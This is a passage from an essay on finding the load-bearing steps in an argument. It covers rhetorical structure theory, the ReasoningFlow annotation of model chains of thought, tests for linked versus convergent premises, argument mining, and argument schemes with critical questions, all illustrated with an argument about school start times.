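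This speaker is rather like Lehrer's lawyer, whose stated reasoning was good but did not produce the belief. The trip to the store is a reason to come home early, but the speaker asked because of the party. When the other person replies that they have already borrowed a saw, the speaker tells them to come home anyway because a storm is on the way. Analyzing the first two sentences could not reveal the party. The RST site states that the theory describes texts, not the processes of writing or reading them, so an RST tree is at most evidence about support roles.

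### What readers judge important

There is experimental evidence that nuclei matter to readers, but it concerns summaries. Researchers had long assumed that the nuclei of a text would make a good summary of it. *From discourse structures to text summaries* (Marcu, 1997) tested this with five short *Scientific American* texts containing 160 units in total. Thirteen computer science graduate students scored each unit 2 if it belonged in a concise summary, 1 if it belonged only in a longer one, and 0 if it belonged in neither. At least seven of them gave the same score to 140 units, 36 of which received a 2.

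Two linguists trained in RST drew a tree for each text, and Marcu ranked the units by how near the top of the tree they appeared as nuclei. The top-ranked units included 56% of those the students had judged very important, and 66% of the top-ranked units were ones the students had chosen. Random selection would have scored about 26% on both measures. When the units were whole sentences, one linguist's trees scored 69% and 82% on the same measures, compared with about 38% for random selection.

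So nuclei are a fairly good guide to what readers would put in a summary, but not necessarily to what supports a conclusion. The shortest text describes the weather on Mars, and 12 of the 13 students gave a 2 to the clause stating that the planet is very cold. Most gave a 0 to the clauses that explain the cold by the planet's distance from the sun and its thin atmosphere. Most gave only a 1 to the temperature readings, which are the best evidence in the passage that Mars is cold.

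These scores make sense for a summary. A reader who wants the main point of the school argument needs step 8 and perhaps a mention of sleep, but not the survey's response rate. That rate may matter a lot, though, for deciding whether to believe step 8. Marcu didn't ask the students which units someone who doubted the conclusion would need, and I expect the scores would have been quite different if he had.

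Page layout also seems to have affected the students' choices. In two of the texts, one linguist's trees followed the paragraph breaks, while the other's followed what that linguist saw as the logical organization. The students' scores were closer to the trees that followed the paragraph breaks. Moving a paragraph break can change how prominent a claim looks without changing what the claim supports.

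### ReasoningFlow

Mann and colleagues developed RST from edited or carefully prepared texts. Chains of thought are messier, because models often abandon a plan or correct themselves mid-calculation. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a scheme for model reasoning. It represents a chain of thought as a graph, with steps as nodes and the links between them as edges. Edges always go from an earlier step to a later one, and they can cross. RST trees don't allow crossing links, and the researchers estimate that following that rule would mean removing about 43% of their edges.

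Annotators choose among eight node types. The examples here are from an imaginary chain of thought about the school:

| Node type | Example |
|---|---|
| Planning | "Let me start with sleep." |
| Restatement | "The survey found 6.4 hours." |
| Fact | "Teenagers tend to fall asleep late." |
| Reasoning | "So pupils are 1.6 hours short of eight." |
| Assumption | "Suppose the buses can't change." |
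| Example | "Take a pupil who falls asleep at midnight." |
| Reflection | "That seems like a lot." |
| Conclusion | "School should start at nine." |

A ninth label, Context, covers the text the user supplied. The 14 edge types belong to four groups:

| Group | Edge types |
|---|---|
| Reason | infer (premise to result), execute (plan to the step that carries it out), restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify |
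| Plan | proceed (a step to the plan it prompts), verify (a step to a plan for checking it), decompose (a plan to a more detailed one), backtrack (a plan to an alternative) |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain (a step to a remark about it) |
| Validate | support (a step to another that reaches the same claim independently), attack (a step to one that contradicts or corrects it) |

The "support" edge is narrower than a support role because it marks only that two separately derived statements agree. The "infer" edge is the closest to a support role.

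The scheme aims to link each step to the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to judge whether it is correct. This is close to asking which earlier steps are necessary and jointly sufficient for it. An earlier paper, also called *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), proposed tracing these links back from the final answer to find the steps needed to derive it.

Suppose the model first writes that pupils are 2.6 hours short of eight, then corrects this to 1.6 and uses the corrected figure to argue for a nine o'clock start. Tracing the premises back from the conclusion would reach 1.6 and the survey result, but not 2.6. This would improve on looking for nuclei if the edges are right.

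### How much human checking the graphs received

Four of the paper's authors annotated by hand 31 chains of thought, about 2,100 steps in total, that QwQ-32B-Preview had written in answer to questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two annotators labelled each chain independently. Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and found 0.885 for nodes and 0.919 for edges.

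These figures are high, but the conditions made agreement easier. One author had already divided every chain into steps, so the annotators couldn't disagree about where a step began. It is also unclear how well people outside the project would do with the same instructions. Most disagreements about nodes were over whether to label them Reasoning or something else. For example, one annotator labelled a sentence about using the midpoint formula as Reasoning and another labelled it as Planning.

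Gemini models then annotated 1,260 more chains, with 247,700 steps in total. Five models had written these chains, and each model had answered 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 science questions and 24 debating questions, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. So only the 120 chains that answer debating questions contain the kind of argument in the school example.

On the hand-annotated chains, the best Gemini models had F1 scores of 0.865 for nodes and 0.646 for edges. Because of technical failures, the researchers used a weaker model for the edges in 289 of the new chains, and its score for edges was 0.583.

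The debating chains received very little human checking. One person corrected the labels on 30 machine-annotated chains, ten of them from the debating questions. Compared with the corrected versions, the original labels scored 0.909 for nodes and 0.869 for edges. Lee and colleagues don't give separate scores for the ten debating chains, and they note that the scores would probably have been lower if the person had annotated from scratch. They also checked how well a model had matched steps in the debating chains to similar human-written arguments, but that check was for rating step quality and doesn't test the edges. No two people independently annotated the same debating chain, so there is no agreement figure for informal argument.

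The structure of the debating chains makes this gap more serious. In mathematics, one inference often leads directly to another, but in the debating chains the model tends to announce one point after another, and "proceed" edges join the announcements. If a chain of thought discussed sleep, then buses, then parents, those edges would record the order of the topics but not which of them the conclusion needs.

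Another problem for ordinary prose is that edges can only go forward. This fits the causal role, because a step can't influence words the model has already written. But people often state a conclusion before their reasons, so edges for the support role sometimes need to go backward. If the school argument began with step 8, no edge could go from the sleep evidence back to it.

The instructions tell the annotating model not to split a sentence that gives a claim first and then the reason for it. One of their examples is a sentence that opposes a ban on cigarettes "since" they bring in tax. The whole argument becomes a single node, so the annotation doesn't show the link between its premise and its conclusion.

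### What the graphs show about errors

Lee and colleagues used the graphs to trace mistakes in the mathematics and science chains. A Gemini model labeled each reasoning step correct or incorrect, and the graph showed whether the incorrect steps connected to the final answer. In the three models trained for long reasoning, 79.6% of incorrect steps never connected to the final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct final answer, and 14.4% connected to a wrong one. These percentages weight each combination of model and subject equally. If each error is weighted equally instead, about 83% are unconnected.

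The researchers examined 30 of the unconnected errors by hand. In 40% of cases the model had abandoned the approach containing the error, and in 33% it had corrected the mistake. Only three looked unconnected because the annotation had missed an edge. So most of the wrong steps a reviewer counts in one of these chains will have no support role.

Corrections were more useful than the statements they replaced. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, 64% of the original statements were right, compared with 84% of the replacements. The models used 20% of the replacements to reach a correct final answer, but only 5% of the originals.

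Some reasoning depends on a false step. A proof by contradiction, for example, assumes something false and shows that it leads to an absurdity. The graphs contain 161 cases of this pattern. By contrast, removing a Reflection, such as "this seems off", by definition leaves the reasoning logically complete. Reflections can still help predict whether a step is correct. Steps that the models commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 45.6% for steps they commented on negatively.

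The main result on errors seems fairly reliable for reasoning models, but the exact percentages are less so. When the researchers checked 153 of the steps that Gemini had marked as wrong, about a fifth were not errors. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics chains, the share of errors that were unconnected hardly changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The result also doesn't hold for every model. For Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't trained for long reasoning, only 34% of errors in mathematics and 39% in science were unconnected.

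An error may have affected the answer even if the graph doesn't connect the two. A model could overestimate the cost of an 8:30 start, reject that option because of the mistake, and then argue for nine from the sleep evidence alone. The graph might then show no path from the mistake to the conclusion, even though the model would have recommended 8:30 if it had estimated the cost correctly.

Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with one measure of causal influence from a method called Thought Anchors. The measure is how much the probabilities of the words in a later step change when the model cannot attend to an earlier one. They applied it to two models' reasoning chains in mathematics and science, and used the scores to predict which steps had an edge between them. The scores did little better than linking each step to its nearest predecessors. The researchers also looked at 30 of the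 highest-scoring pairs that had no edge, and annotation mistakes explained only 23% of them.

They conclude that causal dependence between steps doesn't follow the structure of the text. This may well be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Choosing the nearest steps is hard to beat when most edges are short, and the annotating model was instructed to expect most links to join nearby steps. The masking scores might also be a poor measure of influence. The researchers left out the debating chains, so the comparison provides no direct evidence about informal arguments.

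## Mapping which premises work together and which stand alone

Drawing an arrow from each of three premises to a conclusion doesn't show whether the conclusion needs all three or whether any one would be enough. A reader needs to know this to find the load-bearing steps, so philosophers who study everyday argument distinguish several kinds of support.

Support is serial when the conclusion of one piece of reasoning is a premise of the next. Linked premises support a conclusion only together, while convergent premises each support it separately. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces this distinction to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas. Since one argument can contain all these kinds of support, Goddu (2007), in *Walton on Argument Structure*, recommends using the terms for structures within an argument, not for whole arguments.

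The school argument contains all of them:

```
3 ---> 2 --+
       4 --+---> 8 <--- 6
       5 --+

7 ---> answers an objection to 8

1      (no connection)
```

Steps 2, 4 and 5 are linked and together make up one reason: pupils are short of sleep, the shortage harms their learning, and a later start would let them sleep longer. Step 3 gives serial support, because the response rate backs up step 2, which helps to support step 8. Step 6, the saving on buses, is a separate reason that converges with the sleep group on step 8. Step 7 answers a worry about parents who start work early but gives no reason to start at nine, and step 1 supports none of the other steps.

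Some theorists would instead group step 7 with the reasons already given. Pragma-dialectics, an approach described in Yu and Zenker's *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (2022), treats an argument as a defence against a critic's doubts, so answering a counter-reason is part of the same defence as those earlier reasons.

The unstated warrant about helping learning also belongs in the sleep group. The bus saving needs a different warrant, perhaps that a school should save money where it can.

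### What the map implies

If step 5 is wrong, the sleep argument fails, even if steps 2 and 4 are true. Step 3 then no longer supports the conclusion either, since it only made step 2 more believable. The bus savings argument doesn't depend on step 5, and the sleep argument doesn't depend on step 6.

So to leave step 8 with no support, a critic has to reject both step 6 and any one member of the sleep group. Rejecting step 3 only makes the 6.4 hours less certain. Rejecting step 7 brings back the objection about parents, which may outweigh the reasons for nine but doesn't remove them.

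The philosophers James Freeman and Douglas Walton both defend the distinction on these grounds. Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, quotes Walton as saying that a critic needs to know whether to refute both premises or only one. But the distinction helps only if the critic can work out which premises belong together, and the groups in the diagram came from a reader's judgment. Philosophers have proposed several tests to make the grouping depend less on individual judgment.

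### Relevance tests

One approach is to consider each premise by itself. If it is still a reason for the conclusion, it is convergent. If a reader needs another premise to see why it matters, the two are linked.

Freeman (2024), in *Reply to Yu and Zenker*, gives the example of an argument that Martina will get a scholarship because she scored in the 98th percentile. A second premise, that anyone with such a score will get a scholarship, explains why the score matters, so the two premises are linked. If the second premise is instead that Martina is a gifted soccer player, the premises are two separate reasons to expect a scholarship.

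But a linked premise can be relevant without its partner. In Goddu's counterexample, the premises are that George is either not male or a brother and that George is male, and the conclusion is that George is a brother. The premises look like a standard linked pair, but learning that George is male by itself makes it more likely that he is a brother. Step 2 of the school argument has the same problem, since many people who heard only that pupils sleep 6.4 hours on school nights would see a reason for a later start.

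Walton raised a similar objection to Freeman. Freeman replied that the reader must put the other premise completely out of mind, which is stricter than treating it as unproved (Hitchcock 2015, *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage*). This is hard when the other premise is common knowledge, for example that people who can get up later tend to sleep longer.

Freeman's later criterion avoids this exercise by using the form of the inference. Premises are linked if the rule behind the inference has a "mediating element", a term that at least two premises share and that doesn't appear in the conclusion. For example, Petersen is a Swede, and most Swedes are not Catholic, so Petersen is probably not Catholic. The general rule is that if *x* is an *S*, and most *S*s are *P*, then *x* is probably *P*. The mediating element is the placeholder *S*, which here stands for Swedes. Hitchcock points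 out that only a placeholder in the rule counts, so a repeated word isn't enough. The repetition of "sleep" in steps 2, 4 and 5 is therefore only a clue that those steps are linked.

This criterion has counterexamples too. Someone might argue that the hall is free, the band is free, and so the hall and the band are both free. The premises share no mediating element in Freeman's sense, because the rule just joins two statements with "and". They are therefore convergent under Freeman's criterion, but the conclusion is false if either premise is false.

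### Support tests

In a support test, an analyst takes a premise away and sees what happens to the conclusion. Yu and Zenker list five such tests that Walton collected. In four of them, the analyst treats one premise either as false or as unknown, and counts the premises as linked if the conclusion then has either no support or too little. In the fifth, the premises are linked if they support the conclusion much more strongly together than separately.

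These tests work well on Hitchcock's example of a linked argument, which concludes that Mars has no life because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium and would not be if there were life there. If either premise is unknown, the other falls well short of establishing the conclusion.

Tests that suspend one premise and check whether the other gives enough support work badly when the two premises differ in strength. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, considers an argument in which one premise is sufficient and the other isn't. The argument counts as linked if the sufficient premise is suspended, because too little support remains, but as convergent if the other is suspended, because enough remains.

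A test for "no support" also has trouble with false premises. Yu's example is an argument that an air conditioner is better than a fan because it is cheaper and easier to install. Most people would call these separate reasons, but the test counts them as linked because both are false, so neither gives any support when the other is suspended.

### Yanal's summing test

Yanal (1991), in *Dependent and Independent Reasons*, tried to make the comparison exact with probabilities. Suppose one premise by itself gives the conclusion a probability of 0.3, and another by itself gives it 0.4. The first leaves 0.7 unknown. The second removes 0.4 of that, or 0.28, so the total is 0.58. In general, if the separate probabilities are *p* and *q*, the "ordinary sum" is

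*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If the actual probability given both premises equals this sum, the premises are convergent. If it jumps above the sum, they are linked.

Yanal applies this to the argument that someone is in the study because she is either in the kitchen or in the study, and she isn't in the kitchen. Yanal gives the conclusion a probability of 0.5 based on the first premise alone and, arbitrarily, 0.1 based on the second alone. The ordinary sum is 0.55, but together the premises make the conclusion certain, so they are linked.

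Goddu (2003), in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, found simple cases where the test fails. Suppose someone argues that today is probably a weekday because the mail came and Tom went to work. These look like two separate signs. The mail comes every day except Sunday, which gives a probability of 0.83, and Tom's work pattern gives 0.88. The ordinary sum is about 0.98, but counting the days on which both things happen gives only 0.936. By Yanal's test, convergent premises would match the sum and linked premises would exceed it, so these premises are neither.

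Counting anything at or below the sum as convergent leaves the test with another problem. Goddu changes Tom's schedule so that he works every weekday, almost every Sunday and one Saturday in a hundred. The sum is then about 0.97 and the actual probability is 0.998, so the premises are linked. It would be odd if changing Tom's schedule turned two reasons into one.

Goddu also explains that the formula looked plausible because it gives the right answer when each premise describes an independent cause that could produce the result alone. If Al hits a target 90% of the time and Bob 80%, and both shoot, the chance that at least one hits it is 98%. But the mail and Tom's trip to work are signs of a weekday and don't cause it. Most premises in informal arguments are probably more like these signs than like independent causes.

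### Vorobej's TRUE test

Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, uses only three levels of support: conclusive, partial and none. TRUE stands for "type reduction upon elimination". Premises that give the conclusion some support are linked if removing at least one of them lowers the level, from conclusive to partial or from partial to none. Otherwise they are convergent.

TRUE handles some arguments that are difficult for other tests. For example, one argument concludes that all queens are rich from 26 rich queens, Anne to Zenobia. The full list supports the conclusion much better than Queen Anne does alone, so a test that compares each premise with the whole set classifies the argument as linked. TRUE classifies it as convergent because removing one queen leaves 25 and hardly weakens the support. It also classifies as convergent an argument for buying a car because it is cheap and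 safe and has the best ride and warranty.

Vorobej admits that TRUE conflicts with some reasonable intuitions. David Conway argued that Nadine must be a platypus because she both lays eggs and suckles her young, and he offered this argument as intuitively linked. Each fact alone gives a little support, and the two together still fall short of proof because echidnas also do both. Removing either fact therefore leaves partial support, so the argument is convergent under TRUE. This seems wrong because the combination is so unusual. Yanal disagrees even about generalizations like the one about queens, and counts a hundred observations of black crows as linked.

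TRUE is also unhelpful for the school argument as a whole. The reasons give partial support, and they still do if any one step is removed, because either the sleep group or the bus saving remains. So TRUE identifies no linked premises unless someone has already separated the sleep steps from the bus step. Goddu notes that three premises can be grouped into reasons in five ways. The four steps that directly support step 8 can be grouped in 15 ways, so trying every grouping is tedious even in a very short argument.

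### Whether the distinction is worth drawing

Conway (1991), in *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments*, argued that nobody had drawn the distinction in a way that made it both clear and important. Goddu (2006) argued that even a clear version would be useless.

Goddu's main target is the claim that structure shows a critic which premises to refute. The example is an argument that a die must be a cube because it is red and shows an odd number. Goddu describes several collections of dice and says that the number of premises a critic must refute changes with the collection, although the argument's form stays the same. The published numbers don't quite work. The only dice that aren't cubes have nothing but even numbers, so an odd number proves by itself that the die is a cube. But the example is easy to repair. Suppose someone picks a die at random from one of these boxes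 and rolls it:

| Box | Chance of a cube if red | Chance of a cube if odd | Chance of a cube if both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red cube, 8 red pyramids with only even numbers, 8 blue pyramids with only odd numbers | 11% | 6% | 100% |
| 8 red cubes, 8 blue cubes, 1 red pyramid with only even numbers, 1 blue pyramid with only odd numbers | 89% | 89% | 100% |

If 80% is good enough, a critic can defeat the argument about the first box by refuting either premise, but has to refute both to defeat the argument about the second. If the conclusion has to be certain, refuting either premise is enough for the second box too. So whether the premises work together or stand alone depends on facts about the dice and on how much support the conclusion needs, neither of which appears in the wording.

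This objection is strong against inferring an argument's structure from the form of its sentences, but weaker against a map that takes background facts into account, as the school map does. A reader might know from other research that a later start lengthens sleep, and for that reader, removing step 5 would weaken the argument only a little. The map could include this, but it would then describe the argument as judged by a reader with that knowledge.

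Walton gave two other uses for the distinction, and Goddu rejects both. Walton thought it helps to show when an argument begs the question, meaning that a premise depends on the conclusion. If one of two premises does this, the argument fails only if the other premise isn't enough alone, and Goddu thinks the dice example already shows that an argument's structure doesn't settle whether it is enough. Walton also thought that recognizing a linked structure helps with finding unstated premises. Goddu replies that the help comes from recognizing the form of the inference, which a reader can do without knowing what linked premises are.

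In 2007 Goddu outlined a way to evaluate arguments without deciding which premises are linked. The critic draws a diagram that shows only which statements act as both a conclusion and a premise. The critic then checks whether the premises are enough for each conclusion, looks for a premise that fails, and checks whether the remaining premises are still enough. For two or three premises, this is probably quicker than arguing about structure. With more premises, there are many combinations to try removing, and a provisional grouping at least helps the critic choose which to try first. In the school argument, the critic would start by removing steps 5 and 6 together.

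Hitchcock, whose position falls between Goddu's and Freeman's, considers the distinction between linked and convergent support useful, but applies it primarily to ways of supporting a claim and only secondarily to arguments or premises. Support is convergent if the premises divide into considerations that each count for the conclusion, and linked if they don't. For some arguments, the case for dividing the premises is about as good as the case against, so there may be no fact about whether their support is linked or convergent.

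For Hitchcock, the benefit of treating reasons as convergent is that a critic can judge the relevance of each one separately. Someone could accept that a later bus run saves money but deny that money should affect when children start school. Questioning relevance in this way makes sense for step 6 but much less sense for step 4, which is only the claim that tired teenagers learn less.

Hitchcock also argues that refuting one linked premise doesn't always refute the reason. In Hitchcock's example, an argument concludes that there is no life on Mars from three premises: life would make the atmosphere unstable, the atmosphere is stable, and Mars is an asteroid. Hitchcock counts the premises as linked, but the false claim that Mars is an asteroid doesn't harm the argument. "We need to check and see," Hitchcock writes, and the same applies to the sleep group. A map lets a reader predict what will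 happen if a premise fails, but someone still has to test the prediction.

### Whether the tests judge strength too early

Analysts usually work out an argument's structure before they judge its quality. Yu and Zenker object that all these tests reverse that order, because an analyst can't tell whether a conclusion loses too much support without first judging how strong the support is. That judgement also assumes something about whether the premises are acceptable.

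They use two arguments that someone has been swimming to illustrate a further problem. The first has the premises that the person's swimming suit is wet and that their hair is plastered down, which most people would call convergent. The second has the premises that the suit is wet and that a wet suit implies swimming, which most people would call linked. If convergent premises are sufficient alone and linked ones aren't, the wet suit is sufficient in the first argument but not in the second, although the conclusion is the same.

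Freeman replied in 2024 that a reader can recognize something as a reason without judging how strong it is. A wet suit can be a reason to think that someone has probably been swimming, even if it doesn't prove it. Freeman also suggests that a reader can tell linked premises from convergent ones by imagining what a questioner would have asked to prompt the second premise. The premises are linked if the question is "Why is that relevant?" and convergent if it is "Can you give me an additional reason?"

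This is a good answer to the charge about strength, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency. If the wet suit is relevant by itself in the first argument, it is also relevant by itself in the second, where Freeman's original test requires it to be irrelevant by itself. The mediating element may avoid the problem because it concerns the rule connecting the premises, not whether each premise is relevant by itself.

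Yu's 2025 paper appeared in the next issue of the same journal, *Informal Logic*, but doesn't discuss Freeman's reply. In it, Yu now accepts that Freeman's idea of relevance doesn't depend on strength, and criticizes relevance tests only for the inconsistency.

Yu's own proposal uses argument schemes, which are common patterns of informal reasoning. An argument is linked if it can fit only one scheme, and only once, and convergent if it can fit several schemes or the same scheme several times. The premises that Warren Buffett is an expert in investing and that he recommends Coca-Cola are linked, because both are parts of one argument from expert opinion. The wet suit and the plastered hair are convergent, because each is a separate argument from signs. Adding the premise that a wet suit implies swimming only fills in part of the argument from the suit. The analyst never has to decide whether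 the suit is sufficient, so the inconsistency disappears.

The proposal moves the difficulty to counting schemes. Yu argues that disagreements about which scheme an argument fits won't usually change the count, and points to a published list of 65 schemes. The sleep group may be an exception. A reader could treat it as one argument from good consequences, in which a later start leads to more sleep and so to more learning. But step 5 is about nearby schools, and applying it to this school looks like a separate argument from analogy. The group would then contain two schemes, even though its steps clearly need each other.

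The order of analysis and evaluation matters less for finding load-bearing steps than the philosophers' dispute suggests. Vorobej had already replied to a similar objection in 1994 that evaluation has many stages, so an early judgement of support can guide later ones. Working out what a conclusion depends on also partly involves judging how strongly the premises support it. It seems reasonable to group premises provisionally, using the questioner's two questions or a count of schemes, and to revise the groups if tests contradict them.

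### Argument mining

Argument mining uses software to find arguments in text and map them. A system finds the stretches of text that belong to an argument, classifies them as claims or premises, and predicts which ones are connected and whether each connection is support or attack.

On the school argument, a good system would label step 8 as the main claim, leave step 1 unconnected, and predict support from step 3 to step 2 and from steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 to step 8. Step 7 is harder because the writer never states the objection it answers, so there is no step for it to attack. If separate programs do the three parts in sequence, errors carry forward, since a program can't connect a premise that an earlier one missed. A language model can do all three parts in one response, but it can still get the connections wrong.

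Language models seem to have the most trouble finding the links between steps. The Gemini models that Lee and colleagues tested were much better at labelling the steps in a chain of thought than at finding the links between them, and their best F1 score for links was 0.646. That test used mathematics and science, so the score is only a rough guide to informal argument, where the links are often less explicit and the system may have to find the steps too.

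An error rate of this size matters more for a group of premises than for a single link. If a system had a 65% chance of getting each link right, independently of the others, it would get all three links from the sleep group to step 8 right only about 27% of the time. This is only an illustration, since F1 is not a probability. A map could have most of its links right and still leave out step 5.

Even a system that predicts every connection correctly may not show which premises are linked in the philosophers' sense. In a widely used collection of 402 student essays, by Christian Stab and Iryna Gurevych, each premise has its own arrow to a claim or another premise, so a system trained on these essays learns to predict separate arrows. Andreas Peldszus and Manfred Stede's collection of short argumentative texts does have a label for a premise that works only together with another.

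The schemes for chains of thought cover part of this. TRACE draws no links between premises. In ReasoningFlow, several "infer" edges into one step usually mean the premises work together, because annotators should link a step only to what a reader needs to judge it. But if a model weighed sleep and buses together and then recommended nine o'clock, steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 would all have "infer" edges to the conclusion, and none of the 14 edge types would distinguish the three sleep steps from the bus saving.

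Four plain arrows into step 8 could mean that it needs all four premises or that any one of them is enough, so a reader can't tell whether step 5 is necessary. This is easy to fix by having the system group its premises and draw one arrow from each group, as in the diagram of the school argument. Someone then has to check the groups, because a language model can group premises together even when the conclusion doesn't need them all.

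## Using argument schemes and critical questions to find what a conclusion depends on

Yu used argument schemes to count reasons, but a more direct use is to ask the list of questions that comes with each scheme. An argument of that kind needs good answers to them, and asking them helps a reader find the steps its conclusion depends on.

Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno set out the standard theory in a 2008 book, which describes more than 60 schemes. These are templates for everyday arguments, with blanks for the particular people, actions and claims. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, trace the idea back to the "topics" of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. The arguments are defeasible, and the critical questions cover what could defeat them. An unfavourable answer may count against the conclusion itself, or it may mean that the premises no longer support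 the conclusion.

### Two schemes in full

An argument from expert opinion concludes that a claim is true because an expert says it is. *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) provides the general form used here, and *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) provides the example.

| Part | General form | Example |
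|---|---|---|
| Premise | Source E is an expert in subject S | Unstated: Dr Smith is an expert in skin care |
| Premise | E asserts that claim A, which belongs to S, is true | Dr Smith says nobody needs sunscreen in May |
| Conclusion | A is true | Nobody needs sunscreen in May, so you don't need it today |

The critical questions for this example are:

- Is Dr Smith an expert in skin care?
- Do other experts in the field agree?
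- Is Dr Smith trustworthy, or possibly biased?
- What exactly did Dr Smith say, and can anyone check it?
- Does the claim fit what is known about the sun in May?

Practical reasoning moves from a goal to an action. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's example is from a debate in the 2016 American presidential election.

| Part | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | There is a goal G | The economy should be fairer |
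| Premise | Action A is a means to G | Raising the minimum wage would make it fairer |
| Conclusion | A ought to happen | The minimum wage ought to go up |

Its critical questions are:

- Do other relevant goals conflict with a fairer economy?
- Could a different action achieve it, and which would be most efficient?
- Would raising the minimum wage have other consequences that matter?
- Is it practically possible?

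### Applying a scheme to the school argument

To use an argument scheme, a reader identifies which scheme the argument follows, fills in its premises from the text, and asks whether each premise is true. The reader then asks the scheme's critical questions. A step is load-bearing in its support role if an unfavourable answer to a question about it would defeat the inference.

The school argument recommends an action, so practical reasoning is a natural choice. It applies twice, because sleep and bus savings serve different goals.

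| Slot | Sleep argument | Bus argument |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Unstated: pupils should learn more | Unstated: the school should save money |
| Means | Steps 2, 4 and 5 | Step 6, and unstated: a nine o'clock start fits the later bus run |
| Conclusion | Step 8 | Step 8 |

The writer left out both goals, and the sleep goal is part of the warrant that the Toulmin analysis supplied. The missing premise about the buses is easier to overlook. If the later run gets to school at twenty past nine, step 6 can be true and still give no reason to start at nine.

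The means slot for sleep also depends on an analogy between nearby schools and this one. The analogy holds only if the schools are similar, a premise the writer also leaves out. A critic could ask whether the pupils have similar journeys and bedtimes, or whether any similar school moved its start time without its pupils sleeping longer.

Here are the main questions, with an unfavourable answer to each:

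| Question | Unfavourable answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Are pupils here short of sleep? | They sleep eight and a half hours | Defeats the sleep argument at step 2 |
| Does the shortage harm learning? | Teenagers learn as well on six hours | Defeats it at step 4 |
| Would a later start lengthen sleep here? | Pupils would go to bed an hour later | Defeats it at step 5 |
| Does another goal conflict? | The school wants daylight for sport after lessons | May outweigh both arguments; no step deals with it |
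| Would another action do as well? | Setting less homework would add as much sleep | Removes the sleep argument's case for nine; no step deals with it |
| Are there bad consequences? | Some parents leave for work before nine | Step 7 answers this |
| Is it possible? | Teachers' contracts fix the hours | Defeats both arguments; no step deals with it |

The load-bearing steps are steps 2, 4 and 5 in the sleep argument and step 6 in the bus argument, which match the groups on the support map. Step 1 doesn't fill a slot in an argument scheme or answer a critical question.

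One scheme can also apply inside another. If step 4 had begun "A sleep researcher told the governors that", a reader would first apply the questions about expert opinion to it. If the researcher turned out to have studied only adults, the governors would have no good reason to accept step 4, and the sleep argument would fail.

### What this adds to a support map

Unlike the map, the scheme shows what the argument depends on outside the text. Three of the questions in the table aren't addressed by any written step, so a reader couldn't find those weaknesses by deleting the writer's sentences, just as they couldn't find the warrant that way.

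Argument schemes also somewhat limit which unstated premises a reader can supply. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators can record an implicit premise in a tweet if they can name the scheme and show how the tweet fits it. This rules out some invented premises, but when a scheme includes a goal, a careless analyst could still state that goal too broadly.

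The map could show only that step 7 answers an objection to step 8. The scheme also shows that the objection is about consequences, and why a writer who recommends an action would expect it.

### Where schemes give unclear results

Many passages fit two schemes. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues discuss the argument that masks reduce Covid transmission "according to WHO", offered in a debate about the right not to wear one. The argument appeals to an expert source and also suggests that people should wear masks because doing so has good results. In *Classifying the Patterns of Natural Arguments*, Macagno and Walton (2015) explain that natural arguments combine semantic relations with types of reasoning. For example, Step 5 combines cause and effect with analogy.

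The choice between schemes can change what a reader finds. The school argument also fits argument from consequences, in which an action should happen because it would have good results. That scheme has no premise that states a goal, so a reader who chose it might never write down the goal of helping pupils learn. The governor who cares more about parents' working hours would dispute that goal. When two schemes fit, asking both sets of questions is safest.

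Researchers also work with different lists of schemes. Calvo Figueras and Agerri used the 18 most frequent schemes in their debates, while Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues used seven and merged the schemes for good and bad consequences into one. One collection of election debates has 413 arguments spread across 60 schemes, or about seven arguments per scheme. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues designed a tree of questions to guide annotators through the choice (*A Decision Tree for Annotating Argumentation Scheme Corpora*). People often disagree about labels, and the tree should make them more consistent, but a passage can still fit a scheme on another branch.

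Critical questions don't measure how much an unfavourable answer weakens an argument, which is their most serious limitation for finding load-bearing steps. The answer to "Do other experts agree?" is unfavourable whether one expert dissents or fifty do. If the survey had found 7.6 hours of sleep instead of 6.4, pupils would still be short of eight hours, but the case for changing the timetable would be much weaker. Two governors could therefore agree on every answer in the table and still disagree about whether the argument supports its conclusion.

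### Classifying schemes by machine

In *Argumentation Schemes and their Application in Argument Mining*, Walton wanted a method that used schemes to help students find arguments in newspapers and on the internet. Getting software to recognize the schemes was hard at first. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite a 2021 test in which BERT, an early language model, picked the right category out of seven only 27.5% of the time.

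Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues tested seven newer models on 686 arguments from the debating site Kialo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 score of 0.65 across seven schemes. That was only slightly better than ERNIE, a much smaller model that had already scored 0.63 on the same collection. Asking the models to reason step by step mostly didn't help.

The models did far better on arguments that other language models had written. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both got perfect scores on four schemes, while the best score for human arguments using the same four was 0.72. The generated arguments often make the scheme obvious. One includes the explicit claim that a doctor "is an expert in neuroscience", which few people would write in an online debate.

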